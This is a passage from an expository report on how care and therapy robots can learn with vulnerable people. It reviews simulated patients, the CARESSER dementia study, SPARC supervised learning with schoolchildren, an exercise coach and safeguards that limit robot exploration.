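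Researchers have mostly tested whether simulators of autistic people and people with dementia seem realistic. *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits* (2026) compares a simulated autistic patient with real language from a standard autism assessment. The simulator met every threshold set in advance, but narrowly. Its average similarity in meaning to real answers was 0.400, and the threshold was 0.40. The median was 0.380, so at least half of the individual results were below the threshold.

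In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026), 14 dementia-care experts talked to a simulated person with Alzheimer's disease during simulated everyday care. They rated 112 of its responses and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. They also found recurring mistakes, such as losing track of the care task or behaving in ways that did not fit the care setting. *DemMA* (2026) describes a simulator that adds movements, facial expressions and vocal cues, and experts preferred it to simpler versions. These simulators could help train staff or find situations that a design team had overlooked. But a plausible response may not be what a particular resident would do, and neither evaluation tested whether practising on the simulator improved a robot's behaviour with real people.

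Senft and colleagues' objection therefore still holds for a language model that simply plays a child or patient. It is weaker for a simulator fitted to the individual, provided the task is narrow enough to describe with a small amount of data. A system for people with mild dementia tests that condition.

### CARESSER: preparing a robot from a therapist's work

In *Introducing CARESSER* (2022), Andriella, Torras and colleagues prepared a robot for people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment (a loss of memory or thinking too slight to count as dementia). To spare patients the robot's early errors, they combined recordings of a therapist, the therapist's knowledge and a simulated version of each patient.

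The patient sits at an electronic board with 15 numbered tokens and has to place five of them in the right order, such as the odd numbers from highest to lowest. The robot chooses how much help to give after each move, or when the patient does nothing for too long.

**Observing the therapist.** A therapist first led 11 patients through versions of the exercise, helping as he saw fit. Patients often forgot the goal and quickly became frustrated when they could not find the right token. The team and the clinic's staff then agreed on seven levels of help. At the lowest, the robot only says that it is the patient's turn. It can also encourage the patient, repeat the rule, or point to the correct row, area or token. At the highest, it hands the patient the token.

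This step limited the robot's choices to things a therapist would do, which made it much safer before it started learning. The team added the rule reminder only because of what they had observed, and it later proved the most effective help for patients who were stuck.

The same therapist filled in a questionnaire about each patient in the main study, scoring from 0 to 5 how likely the patient was to make a correct move at various points. He then led each patient through six rounds of the exercise in a single visit. The board recorded the patient's moves, and an experimenter labelled the level of each piece of help.

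**Modelling the patient.** The team used these data to build a Bayesian network for each patient, which is a set of linked probabilities. It estimates whether the next move will be right or wrong, and how fast, or whether there will be no move at all. The estimate depends on the help just given, the number of attempts so far and the stage of the exercise:

P(move | help, attempt, stage) ∝ P(move | help) × P(attempt | move) × P(stage | move)

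The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all possible moves have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a right move, a wrong move and no move are equally likely after a certain hint. With Andriella and colleagues' example starting values, the chance of a right move on the second attempt, in the middle of the exercise, is (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 62%. The therapist's questionnaire supplies values for situations that never came up in the six rounds. A second, simpler network models which level of help the therapist tends to choose.

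**Simulating sessions.** A simulator called GOAL runs the two models together to produce many complete exercises. The simulated therapist sometimes gives less help than the model suggests if the patient has been doing better than their average with the therapist, and sometimes gives more if the patient has been doing worse.

CARESSER uses *inverse reinforcement learning* to find a reward that would explain the behaviour in simulated exercises. The algorithm describes the exercises by features such as the distance to the goal, the number of attempts, the help given and the patient's reaction time. It then adjusts the reward until a robot pursuing it would produce the same average values for these features. The program uses that reward to calculate which level of help to give in each of 36 situations.

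This means the designers don't have to put a number on, say, a patient's frustration. But the reward reflects the therapist's choices only through a model of him, so the robot will learn any errors in that model.

About a week later, the patient did six more rounds with TIAGo, a robot with an arm and a screen for a face. In the three-to-five-minute break after each round, CARESSER updated its models, ran new simulations and calculated a new policy. Each new probability was 40% of the old value plus 60% of the value from the latest round, so by the sixth round the original information had a weight of only 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

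The robot adapts quickly, but a single unusual round can change its behaviour a great deal. CARESSER also updates the model of the therapist using the robot's own actions, so by the later rounds the robot is learning largely from its earlier choices.

### What the two CARESSER studies found

Twenty-six people joined, and 22 completed both the rounds with the therapist and the rounds with the robot. Of those who finished, 12 had mild dementia and 10 had mild cognitive impairment. The researchers had excluded people with severe apathy or severe psychiatric symptoms, whose reactions would probably have been the hardest to simulate.

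The simulator predicted an average of 10.68 attempts per exercise, and the patients needed 9.42 with the robot. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is too little evidence for Andriella and colleagues' conclusion that the simulator estimates performance correctly. The 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from a prediction about half an attempt too low to one three attempts too high, which would be an error of about a third.

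The comparison also uses group averages, so the simulator could be accurate on average but wrong about most individuals. A simulator meant to represent one particular patient has to be accurate for that patient. From the second round onward, the simulator had also received data from the robot's own sessions, so the comparison was not a pure test of prediction.

The therapist sat behind each patient and rated the robot's choices from 1 to 5. His average rating was 3.51 in the first round, then 4.13, 4.38, 4.46, 4.78 and 4.77. The first-round average is the best available measure of what preparation achieved. The robot had never met these patients, yet the therapist rated its first choices somewhat better than neutral, which is much better than one would expect from random help. Preparation was not enough, however, because most of the remaining improvement came during the live rounds.

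It is uncertain how much of the rise came from learning. The therapist who rated the robot was also the one it had copied, and he saw the rounds in order, so he may have got used to its style. No group of patients used a robot with a fixed policy for comparison.

Patients made fewer attempts with the robot than with the therapist, where they averaged 11.55, and their performance varied less from round to round. The robot also gave less direct help, pointing to or handing over tokens 34% of the time, compared with 41% for the therapist. But every patient met the therapist first, so practice and the novelty of the robot could explain part of the improvement. Andriella and colleagues think practice is unlikely to have mattered, because the patients have poor memories and already knew this kind of exercise. Patients rated the exercise as more mentally demanding with the robot (6.27 out of 10,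 compared with 5.15 with the therapist), but they did not report more frustration.

The studies did not test whether the exercises improved anyone's memory, or whether the policy would suit another therapist. They also did not show that the robot saves work, because the therapist had spent an hour or more with each patient to provide the data and was also in the room for the robot's sessions.

CARESSER did not learn when to help. The team set the delay before it helped to the average time the therapist had waited. An exercise coach tested with adults over nine weeks also learned suitable behaviour but not when to offer help.

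The simulated patient could only move correctly, move wrongly or wait, but the real patients did many other things. They tried to talk to the robot, although the researchers had told them it could not understand. They forgot where a wrongly moved token had come from, and sometimes made moves that the robot could not sort out. The robot coped because its designers had programmed it to call the therapist whenever something unexpected happened.

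CARESSER worked as well as it did because its task was small, with far fewer situations and actions than the animal game, and because the board detected every move reliably. A few rounds per patient can be enough to build a useful simulator when designers can list nearly everything a person might do that matters to the task, but they cannot make such a list for an open conversation.

### A second robot in place of the child

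Senft's group twice tested their method for teaching a robot under an adult's supervision before they took it to a school. In 2015, the learning robot interacted with another robot that simulated a human, and in 2017 it worked in a simulated environment. The group acknowledges that neither test showed whether the method could teach a robot to interact with people.

Such tests are still worth doing. They can show whether the robot learns from an adult's choices at all, whether the adult can cancel a bad suggestion in time, and what happens when the software crashes. A team can learn all of this without a child present, and should do so before a child takes part.

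Using a second robot to play the child also has advantages over an on-screen simulation, because the learning robot has to deal with real sensors, noise and delays. But the second robot reacts only as its programmers decided, so it is no better than a simulator at showing how a child will respond. When Senft's group later tested the learning robot with children at the school, its help made no measurable difference to how much they learned. Tests with a robot playing the child could not have shown this, because there would have been no learning to measure.

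### Healthy adults

Healthy adults expose the robot to real human unpredictability, and they can complain, leave or explain what went wrong. This makes them the right people to find confusing instructions, startling movements and faulty sensors. How much the robot can reuse of what it learns from them depends on how closely they resemble the children or other vulnerable people it will meet, in the ways relevant to what it learned.

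*Towards an Adaptive Robot for Sports and Rehabilitation Coaching* (Ross, Broz and Baillie, 2019) describes a plan for a robot coach for both squash players and stroke survivors, who have to repeat exercises alone for long periods and can lose motivation. The researchers planned to observe coaches and physiotherapists, compare how they motivate people, and let the robot adapt to each user. They did not propose athletes as a safer group to practise on, but their plan suggests that a robot might try out different ways of giving praise with squash players before working with stroke survivors. It could not learn from squash players how far to push a weak arm.

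In a design workshop, stroke survivors found the robot's speech much too fast, although its pace had seemed slow and even. Tests with athletes would probably have missed this. With CARESSER, staff also found the robot's speech too fast for most patients, and nobody could slow it down. A short visit by a few people from the intended group, with no learning involved, would have been enough to catch the problem.

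Healthy adults can also be a poor guide to how readily people obey a robot. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot therapist in which only 10% of participants privately questioned its guidance. They warn that blindly following a robot could be dangerous when it has to explore to learn. If healthy adults rarely question a robot, a lack of complaints in the laboratory is weak evidence that its advice was good.

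### Staged rooms

A staged room lets a robot learn by trial and error in a physical setting without entering anyone's home. People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) describes a kindergarten for robots with separate zones for testing, learning and interaction. The robots learn from their own mistakes instead of imitating human movements, and they are to wear an electronic skin that senses touch. One robot said "ouch" when someone gripped its arm firmly.

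The first phase is meant to keep the robots running longer and reduce damage. Both are useful to learn in advance, because a robot that falls over or doesn't notice it is pressing on someone is unfit for a care home. Robots in the facility also walk among visitors, which gives them some experience of people. But someone who chooses to visit a robot exhibition is unlikely to behave like a frightened resident who wakes to find a machine in the room.

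The facility's founders do not see it as a substitute for live learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who leads one of the two organisations behind it, says that robots must keep learning by trial and error for as long as they are in use. In a care home, that would mean continuing to make mistakes with residents. A project that rejects this approach can still let the robot learn to move in a staged room, then stop that learning before the robot goes into use.

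### A rule for dividing the work

Where the robot should learn each part of its job depends on whether a single mistake could do harm that lasts beyond the session and whether the right choice varies with how the particular person reacts.

When the right choice is much the same for everyone, people should settle it in advance, because there is no reason to use a vulnerable person's time on learning it. If a mistake could do lasting harm, learning should never change that choice. When the right choice depends on the person, the robot can start from recordings or a simulator and adjust during live sessions if mistakes are mild, but a professional has to make the choice if a mistake could do lasting harm.

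A robot can learn some personal preferences without trial and error because the person can say what they want. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten people with paralysis described their preferences in their own words, and a language model converted these into settings for a robot's speed, distance and frequency of notifications. The users then reviewed the settings, which also went through a separate clinical safety check. People with mild dementia could often do something similar with a therapist's help.

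For the day centre's memory coach, the division might look like this:

| Part of the job | Lasting harm from one mistake? | Depends on the person? | Where to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum arm speed and volume | Yes | Little | In advance, with engineers and healthy adults |
| Which answers are correct | Yes | No | In advance, with a fixed answer key |
| Which kinds of hint exist | No | Little | In advance, by observing therapists |
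| Pace of speech | No | Yes | Ask the person and the therapist, then check at a first meeting |
| Which hint to give first | No | Yes | Start from therapists' recordings and a simulated patient, then learn live |
| How long to wait before a hint | No | Yes | Start from the therapist's average, then learn live within limits |
| Whether a distressed person should stop | Yes | Yes | The therapist decides, and any clear refusal ends the session |

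The simulated patient has a role in only one row, and the centre should check it before relying on it there. The team can record the simulator's prediction for each person's next session, then compare it with what happens. They should also check whether the prediction is more accurate than a simple guess, such as the group's average score. If it isn't, the simulator has not captured the individual, and the robot should start from the therapist's usual practice instead.

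No substitute can show in advance how a person will feel about this robot once the novelty has worn off, or how their needs will change as an illness progresses. The centre can learn these things only in live sessions, so it should plan those sessions assuming that the prepared policy will sometimes be wrong.

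## Having a professional supervise each action during learning

When a prepared policy is wrong, a professional can still protect the person by checking each of the robot's choices before it acts. The robot in the school animal game learned this way, through a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). Senft and colleagues designed SPARC so that an adult could control the robot completely at first, then do less as the robot improved.

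### How SPARC works

At the start the robot does nothing on its own. An adult, the teacher, operates it from a tablet that shows the same animals as the child's screen. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. The teacher picks an action, such as moving the dragonfly toward a fly, and marks on the tablet what made her choose it.
2. The software stores her choice as an example.
3. Twice a second, the software compares the current situation with its stored examples. If an action looks promising enough, the robot suggests it on the tablet.
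4. The teacher accepts the suggestion, cancels it or picks something else. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay.
5. Her response becomes another example, which affects later suggestions.

Each example consists of an action a, the relevant part of the situation s′, and a reward r. The reward is +1 if the teacher chose or accepted the action and −1 if she cancelled it. Of the 210 numbers that describe the game, s′ includes only those connected to what the teacher marked, so the wolf's energy doesn't affect a lesson about what dragonflies eat. When the teacher replaces a suggestion, the software stores only the replacement.

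The robot chooses by *nearest neighbour*, which means that it looks for the most similar past example of each action. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, adapted the method for an exercise coach and give this formula for similarity:

similarity = 1 − [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] ÷ n

The x values describe the current situation and the y values describe the stored one. All of them lie between 0 and 1, so two identical situations have a similarity of 1. The expected reward of an action is the similarity of its nearest example multiplied by that example's r. The robot suggests the action with the highest expected reward if that reward exceeds a threshold, which the software adjusts as examples accumulate.

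Suppose the teacher once encouraged a child when the value tracking time since the last feeding was 0.6 and the dragonfly's energy was 0.3. Now the values are 0.8 and 0.3. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0, so the similarity is 0.98 and the expected reward of encouragement is +0.98. If the teacher cancelled the nearest example of congratulating, and its similarity is 0.99, the expected reward of congratulating is −0.99. The robot therefore suggests encouragement.

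A single example can determine the robot's suggestion, so one mistaken tap can keep producing the same bad suggestion until the teacher adds a closer example. But the mistake is easy to trace because nearest-neighbour methods can retrieve the examples behind a decision, as Tyshka and Louie point out in *Transparent Learning from Demonstration for Robot-Mediated Therapy*. A therapist could see why the robot suggested saying something, and an engineer could delete the example responsible.

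### One minute with the twenty-third child

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 children in the teaching sessions. The robot made eight suggestions:

| Seconds | What the child had just done | Robot's suggestion | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Fed a fly to the frog | Congratulate | Cancels, then congratulates the child herself at 9.1 |
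| 14.6 | Fed an apple to the fly | Encourage | Accepts |
| 20.6 | Fed the bird to the snake, then tried wheat | Congratulate | Moves the dragonfly toward a fly instead |
| 30.7 | Tried three times to feed an apple to the dragonfly | Encourage | Cancels |
| 34.7 | Picked up the wolf | Repeat the rules | Cancels |
| 38.3 | Picked up the grasshopper | Congratulate | Moves the mouse toward wheat instead |
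| 51.4 | Fed wheat to the mouse | Congratulate | Accepts |
| 54.4 | Fed the mouse again | Congratulate | Cancels |

Even this late in the teaching, the teacher stopped or replaced six of the robot's eight suggestions. None of the six looks dangerous. In the last, the robot would have congratulated the child about two seconds after the previous congratulation, a mild error of the kind a robot can reasonably make early in learning.

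Her own hints had mixed results. After she moved the mouse toward the wheat, the child tried other animals and then fed the mouse correctly. Her hint about the dragonfly failed, and the child was still offering it apples at the end of the minute. She had to decide quickly. She responded to seven of the eight suggestions within three seconds while also watching the game and planning her own hints.

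### What the robot learned in three hours

The teacher, who later became a co-author, was a psychology PhD student who knew the study procedure but not its hypotheses or how the algorithm worked. After two practice sessions, the team erased the robot's memory, and she taught it with 25 children in a little over three hours. The robot then used the learned policy without her control while another 25 children played. A third group of 25 had a passive robot that gave instructions at the start but no help during the game. The 75 children had an average age of 9.4 and came from five classes at two schools.

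When the robot ran alone, it used only kinds of action that the teacher had demonstrated, and it timed them much as she had. For example, it tended to congratulate a child about two seconds after a feeding. This is an achievement for a system choosing among 655 actions after so little teaching.

The robot's action frequencies differed clearly from its supervisor's for four of the five kinds of action that Senft and colleagues compared. They suspect the learning method caused this, because a few stored examples can determine many of the robot's choices. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021) later described the frequencies as similar, but the original figures don't support that.

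Children discovered more correct animal-food pairs with either the supervised or the autonomous robot than with the passive one. They also kept their animals alive longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one. The evidence that they did so with the autonomous robot fell just short of the study's threshold for a clear effect.

The children did not learn more with the supervised or autonomous robot than with the passive one. The researchers tested them before and after the game and calculated what fraction of their missing knowledge they had gained. The average was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the autonomous robot and 0.12 with the passive robot, and the analysis favoured no difference. This may be because some hints moved an animal close to its food, which makes the next feeding easier whether or not the child remembers the pair. An ethics committee judging this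 design would have to weigh its risks against better play but no extra learning.

### Why the teacher's work did not get lighter

Senft and colleagues expected the teacher to accept more suggestions, reject fewer and start fewer actions herself as the 25 sessions went on. None of these numbers showed a clear trend, and a straight line fitted to each explained at most 9% of the variation between sessions.

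In an earlier, more encouraging test, *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) found that SPARC let a robot learn more safely and quickly than a method based on human rewards, without a high workload for the teacher. But that robot worked in a simulated environment, where no child was waiting for a response, so a team that measures its supervisor's workload only in simulation could badly underestimate it.

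According to her diary, the teacher mostly ignored the robot's suggestions in the first three sessions and tried to make it behave well herself. By the third she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions", and dismissing more of them than she wanted to. In the fourth she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth session she let it do more, but in the thirteenth she noticed that she had been "auto-skipping" good suggestions. After several sessions she found the robot easy to control, but she still tended to block its suggestions "even when they are valid".

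The supervisor felt that the work became easier, and Senft and colleagues point out that she could type notes on a laptop at the start of some sessions. She still made as many decisions, so she had probably become quicker at them. But typing takes attention away from the child, which matters a good deal when the robot will act unless someone stops it.

Overloading the teacher also harms the robot's learning. SPARC records a cancelled suggestion as a bad action, even if the teacher cancelled it only because she had no time to think. Her diary suggests that some of the robot's negative examples were good actions. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, observe more generally that when teaching a robot is taxing, the demonstrations get worse and so does the robot's learning. They also object that many systems are designed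 with little thought for the teacher's experience or mental load.

Senft and colleagues blame the teacher's constant workload mainly on the robot making suggestions too often. They propose letting the teacher control the learning settings as well as the robot's actions. A simple addition would be a "not now" button that stops an action without storing it as a bad example.

### The problem with approval by default

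If the robot carries out its suggestions unless the teacher cancels them, she does not have to tap to approve each good one, but any bad one she misses goes ahead as if she had approved it. Senft and colleagues say only that the delay before the robot acts is short, and they do not report how many unwanted actions it carried out.

A supervisor's small lapses add up over a session. Suppose the day centre's memory coach makes 40 suggestions in 20 minutes, half of them unwanted, and the therapist misses one in twenty of those. The chance that the coach carries out at least one unwanted suggestion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she misses only one in 200, the chance is still almost 10%. These rates are invented, but a project could measure its own during rehearsals with healthy adults.

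The robot can be required to wait for the professional to approve each action with a tap. If the professional's attention lapses, the robot then does nothing, which is usually the milder error, though a person who is stuck may need help. This adds work for the professional on every good suggestion. Designers can require approval for some actions and not others, because a late word of encouragement carries very different risks from a jump to a harder exercise.

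It also matters what the software learns when the supervisor doesn't respond. The published flowchart for the school robot allows only two rewards, +1 and −1, so an action that ran because the teacher looked away appears to count as a good example. Winkle and colleagues corrected this in their exercise coach by giving such actions a reward of 0. An action whose nearest example has a reward of 0 then ranks below anything the expert actively chose in a similar situation. The robot still makes the mistake once, but the expert's silence doesn't reinforce it.

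### Did the robot behave acceptably from the start?

Senft and colleagues say that supervision kept the robot safe, since the teacher vetted every action before the robot carried it out. This is convincing for the first few children, because she was choosing nearly every action herself, so the robot was about as safe as a Wizard-of-Oz robot with the same operator. But the safety came from her judgement and speed, so the same software would offer less protection with a slower or less attentive supervisor.

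The study didn't test that protection directly. The published results contain no independent ratings of whether the robot's actions were appropriate and no measure of distress. The team left out sessions that departed from the procedure, including those of three children who dropped out, two from the supervised condition and one from the passive condition. The paper does not give the children's reasons for leaving, which could have included the robot.

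The results also exclude children with special educational needs, who might have needed the most protection. These children did interact with the robot, because the researchers wanted everyone in the class to have a turn. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a supervisor can spot a bad suggestion in time for a child who reacts slowly, unusually or not at all.

There was also only one teacher. She had studied human cognition, had no other pupils to look after, and had a second researcher in the room. A schoolteacher supervising the robot while 29 other children work nearby would have a harder job. Both adults sat out of the child's sight, which helps the child concentrate on the robot but may give the supervisor a poor view of the child's face.

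Even a good supervisor can act for the robot's benefit instead of the child's. *LEADOR* reports that towards the end of the teaching, the supervisor noticed that the robot rarely suggested certain actions, so she used them more often to help it learn them. Some children therefore received help that she had chosen partly to benefit later children. This exploration by the teacher was harmless here, but a therapist who is teaching a robot should put the current patient's needs first, even if the robot learns less.

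The evidence suggests that SPARC can meet the requirement that the robot behave acceptably from the start when the robot chooses from a fixed list of mild actions and an attentive adult watches one person at a time. It is poorly suited to actions that can hurt someone before the supervisor can react. It also hasn't met the later requirement that the robot reduce the professional's workload.

### A fitness instructor teaches an exercise coach

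The school robot met each child once. Winkle and colleagues wanted to know whether an expert could use the same method to teach a robot to treat people differently over several weeks. They put Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, beside a treadmill in a university gym, where it led adults through Couch to 5km, a British health-service programme of 27 running sessions, normally three a week for nine weeks.

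A fitness instructor helped design the robot in six sessions totalling 12.5 hours. He decided what it should be able to say and do, wrote much of its speech, and helped choose the 20 kinds of information it used, including heart rate, running speed, personality scores and how the runner reported feeling. The team later dropped two facial measurements because treadmill vibration made them unreliable.

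The software learned the type of action and its style separately. For example, a runner who was slowing down might get sympathy or a challenge. The instructor watched each teaching session and responded to suggestions on a tablet. He also got to know the runners, which the school study had not allowed, and kept notes on who needed pushing and who started too fast.

Ten adults aged 26 to 60 joined, and nine finished. In the first eight sessions, each participant alternated between a learning robot and one that followed fixed rules written with the instructor. They then had 9 to 13 more sessions with the learning robot. After that, the team let the learning robot run by itself and did not tell the participants.

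The autonomous robot used its actions in much the same proportions as it had under supervision. The instructor had identified two runners as needing different support, and the robot treated them differently, whereas the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. Some runners said that the learning robot had become more helpful or better informed. These results suggest that the robot learned which actions to take with which runners.

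The robot did not learn that doing nothing is sometimes right, so it made a suggestion every time it received new information, which was twice a second. The team had already limited it to one suggestion every ten seconds so that the instructor could keep up. For the autonomous sessions, they raised the interval to 30 seconds, which the instructor had helped to set for the rule-based robot. So the autonomous robot seemed sensible partly because people had set a fixed limit on how often it could act.

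The robot in the school study did reproduce its teacher's timing, in that it learned how soon after a feeding each kind of action should come. But it too made suggestions so often that it overwhelmed its teacher. In both projects the robot was weakest at leaving someone alone when it should, which matters with a person who tires or becomes confused easily.

The comparison with fixed rules also reveals a safety problem. The learning robot could tell jokes and ask a runner to speed up, but the rule-based robot never did, because the instructor could not write general rules for these actions. He thought some of them were risky, since a joke at the wrong moment could sour the session and a badly timed "speed up" could be unsafe. A frail patient who wants to please the robot may follow advice that an adult on a treadmill can ignore.

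The evidence that the learned policy was better than the rules is preliminary. It rests mainly on how often the robots used each action and on selected comments from nine people. One instructor helped create both robots, and the paper reports no measure of fitness or injury.

Teaching took up 151 of the 232 exercise sessions that *LEADOR* reports. Another 49 used the rule-based robot and 32 used the autonomous robot (the 2020 paper reports 28 autonomous sessions). At about half an hour each, the teaching sessions would have taken the instructor around 75 hours. That may be worthwhile if hundreds of people later use the policy, but it is hard to justify for a clinic with a dozen patients.

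### LEADOR: letting the expert lead the whole project

*LEADOR* (Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots) turns these two projects into a general design method with five steps. The team defines the problem, designs the interaction, decides what the robot can sense and do, builds the robot and its teaching tools, and then has an expert teach it where people will use it. In ordinary participatory design, professionals advise and engineers write the robot's behaviour, but here the professional creates it. This suits therapists and teachers who often can't put their timing and tact into rules.

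The final step requires real users and the real setting, with the expert acting as a safeguard from the first session. The robot can still practise beforehand. Senft and colleagues erased what the robot had learned in the two practice sessions because they were running an experiment. A care project has no such reason to start from nothing, and could load the robot with examples from a therapist's rehearsals before the first patient arrives.

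Winkle and colleagues also suggest a gradual handover for robots that go on to learn by reinforcement. The expert first gives plenty of guidance, then acts only as a gatekeeper while the robot improves itself, and later supervises less. Neither foundational study tested this handover. The robot would explore again during the gatekeeper stage, so that stage would depend heavily on the supervisor catching unsuitable actions.

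In both projects, the experts were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions when teaching ended, yet they judged its autonomous behaviour to be good immediately afterwards. The reason is unclear. They may have been rejecting acceptable suggestions, as the diary indicates, or experts may judge a robot more leniently when they are no longer responsible for each action. The fitness instructor said that the robot's suggestions might differ from his own without being wrong. The suggestions may also have influenced what the experts chose to do, but nobody measured this. A high rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret, but a team should find out the reason for it before reducing supervision.

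Supervisors' habits can change as they get used to a robot. Towards the end of the gym study, the instructor sometimes let the next runner start warming up with the robot while he finished stretching with the previous one. *LEADOR* presents this as a useful new way of working together, and it probably was with healthy adults. With a person who has dementia, the same practice could leave the robot unsupervised at the start of the session.

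Neither project's design process included the people the robot was meant to help, and *LEADOR* acknowledges this as a key limitation. An expert in exercise or teaching can still miss how the person interacting with the robot experiences it.

### What newer projects do instead

Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 in which a professional approves each action of a robot as it learns live with vulnerable people. The main results for this approach are six and seven years old. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) still lists SPARC among the ways to automate a robot that a hidden person has been operating. But newer projects mostly use the professional's time in other ways.

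Many therapy robots still have a human operator and do not learn. Elbeleidy, in *Improving Teleoperation Interfaces to Support Therapists in Robot-Assisted Therapy*, says that in practice therapists control the speech and movement of robots for autistic children, because therapy is sensitive and autonomous robots are not yet good enough. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in most robot therapy that supports neurodivergent children's mental health, and calls it too costly and slow to sustain. As an alternative, it describes having the therapist set goals that the robot pursues by itself. The therapist then has fewer decisions to make, but the robot can pursue a good goal with a badly timed action.

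Some experimenters still approve a robot's individual actions when it uses a language model. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026) describes experimenters checking the model's reply before the robot speaks. This protects the listener but doesn't necessarily teach the robot anything. It is probably also harder than supervising SPARC, because the supervisor has to read a new sentence each time while the person waits, whereas a familiar menu option such as "encourage" takes only a glance.

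Other researchers do the teaching before any patient takes part. In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) describe teaching by experts during live sessions as resource-intensive, and judge direct contact with patients potentially risky without a well-validated policy. They had 33 clinicians and trainees act as patients doing arm exercises, including patients whom the robot pushed too hard, while a researcher controlled the robot. They used the resulting 63 sessions, about 16 hours, to build simulated patients, and trained a policy on those. Their approach took far less session time than the gym study, but they tested the policy only on simulated patients.

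Tyshka and Louie were similarly cautious and had four adults imitate autistic children, because a failure could harm a real child's treatment. Their system learned from less than an hour of demonstrations and could show which ones had led to each decision. They criticise SPARC for limiting the robot to a preset list of actions, which someone has to rewrite for each new task. For vulnerable people, that limit is also an advantage, because a therapist can check every action before the first session.

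Professionals can also revise the robot's activities between sessions, when they have time to think. In *Continuous Focus Groups* (2026), therapists in autism care discussed the activities, tried a revised version and met again. They warned early on that some tasks were too demanding for certain children and might frustrate them. This kind of review can catch a poor plan but can't stop a bad action during a session.

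*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which care providers of older adults will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits. The plan does not describe any older adults taking part in the teaching. Before the arms move, the teachers will be able to watch the learned movement in augmented reality, overlaid on the real room. A preview like this would be useful for any robot that moves, because the teacher can reject a bad movement without having to react in seconds.

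### Supervising the memory coach

The day centre could borrow the supervised part of SPARC and change its weakest features. The most useful change is to decide, for each kind of suggestion, what happens if the therapist doesn't respond:

| Suggestion | If the therapist does not respond | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the person after a correct answer | The robot goes ahead | A badly timed kind word does little harm |
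| Give a small hint | The robot goes ahead after a visible countdown | The person may be stuck, and the therapist can step in |
| Make the exercise harder | The robot waits for approval | The change isn't urgent and could make the person feel they have failed |
| Bring up an approved personal topic | The robot waits for approval | The therapist may know that today is a bad day for it |
| Pause the exercise | The robot goes ahead | The therapist can easily restart it |

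The team should at first limit the robot to one suggestion every 30 seconds, and let the therapist lower that rate or switch suggestions off. She should have no other duties during early sessions and sit where she can see the person's face. When the robot acts without a response from her, the software should record that action separately from those she approved.

Someone who did not teach the robot should also watch recordings of the first sessions, with the participants' permission, and count the unwanted actions the robot carried out despite supervision. This count is the most direct measure of whether supervision protected anyone, but neither the school study nor the gym study reported it. The same reviewer can check a sample of cancelled suggestions to see whether they were bad or the therapist was too busy to consider them. If many were good, the robot is learning from cancellations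 caused by the therapist's workload, and the team should slow the suggestions down before teaching it anything more.

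## Limiting what the robot may try on its own

Nobody can approve every prompt from a robot that a child uses at home each evening, and many clinics could not spare staff to do it. When no supervisor is there to cancel a bad action, protection has to come from limits set before the session starts.

### An invented example: two bad prompts out of twelve

Suppose a robot helps an autistic child practise reading at home (the numbers are invented). It has 12 prompts, such as "try that word again" or a cheer with both arms raised. Two of them upset this child, and the designers don't know which. The robot gives 40 prompts a session and picks 20% of them at random to learn.

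That makes 8 random prompts a session. Each has a 2 in 12 chance of upsetting the child, so exploration alone causes about 1.3 upsets a session on average (8 × 2/12). The chance that all eight prompts are harmless is (10/12)⁸, or about 23%, so roughly three sessions in four include at least one upset.

This leaves out the other 32 prompts, which the robot picks because they look best so far. In the first session it has almost no basis for that judgement. If those 32 were no better than prompts chosen at random, the total would be 6.7 upsets.

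At the same rate, exploration would cause about 13 upsets over ten sessions. The robot would learn nothing from many of them, because when it chooses purely at random, it can pick a prompt that it has already found to be bad.

### How five safeguards change the figure

The simplest safeguard is an *action list* in which even the worst choice is mild. A parent and a therapist go through the 12 prompts and remove anything likely to frighten or shame the child. If they catch one of the two bad prompts, 11 remain and the figure falls to 8 × 1/11, or about 0.7. Any bad prompt they miss should be mild enough that the child frowns rather than cries. The list works from the first minute, even if the robot misreads the child completely.

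A *permitted set* is a shorter list of what the robot may try in a particular situation. For example, a cheer may be welcome after a right answer but hurtful after a wrong one. Suppose half of all prompts follow a mistake, and the designers allow only five gentle prompts in that situation, excluding both bad ones. Four of the eight random prompts are then harmless, and the other four cause about 0.7 upsets. This protection depends on the robot recognising the situation. If it mishears a wrong answer as a right one, it will use the wrong set.

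An *action filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule. One rule might allow only two random prompts a session, which lowers the figure to 2 × 2/12, or about 0.3. Another might permanently retire a prompt once it has upset the child. That rule lowers the figure only slightly in the first session, to about 1.0, but each bad prompt can upset the child only once in the whole course. If the robot notices only half the upsets, however, each bad prompt will upset the child twice on average before the filter retires it.

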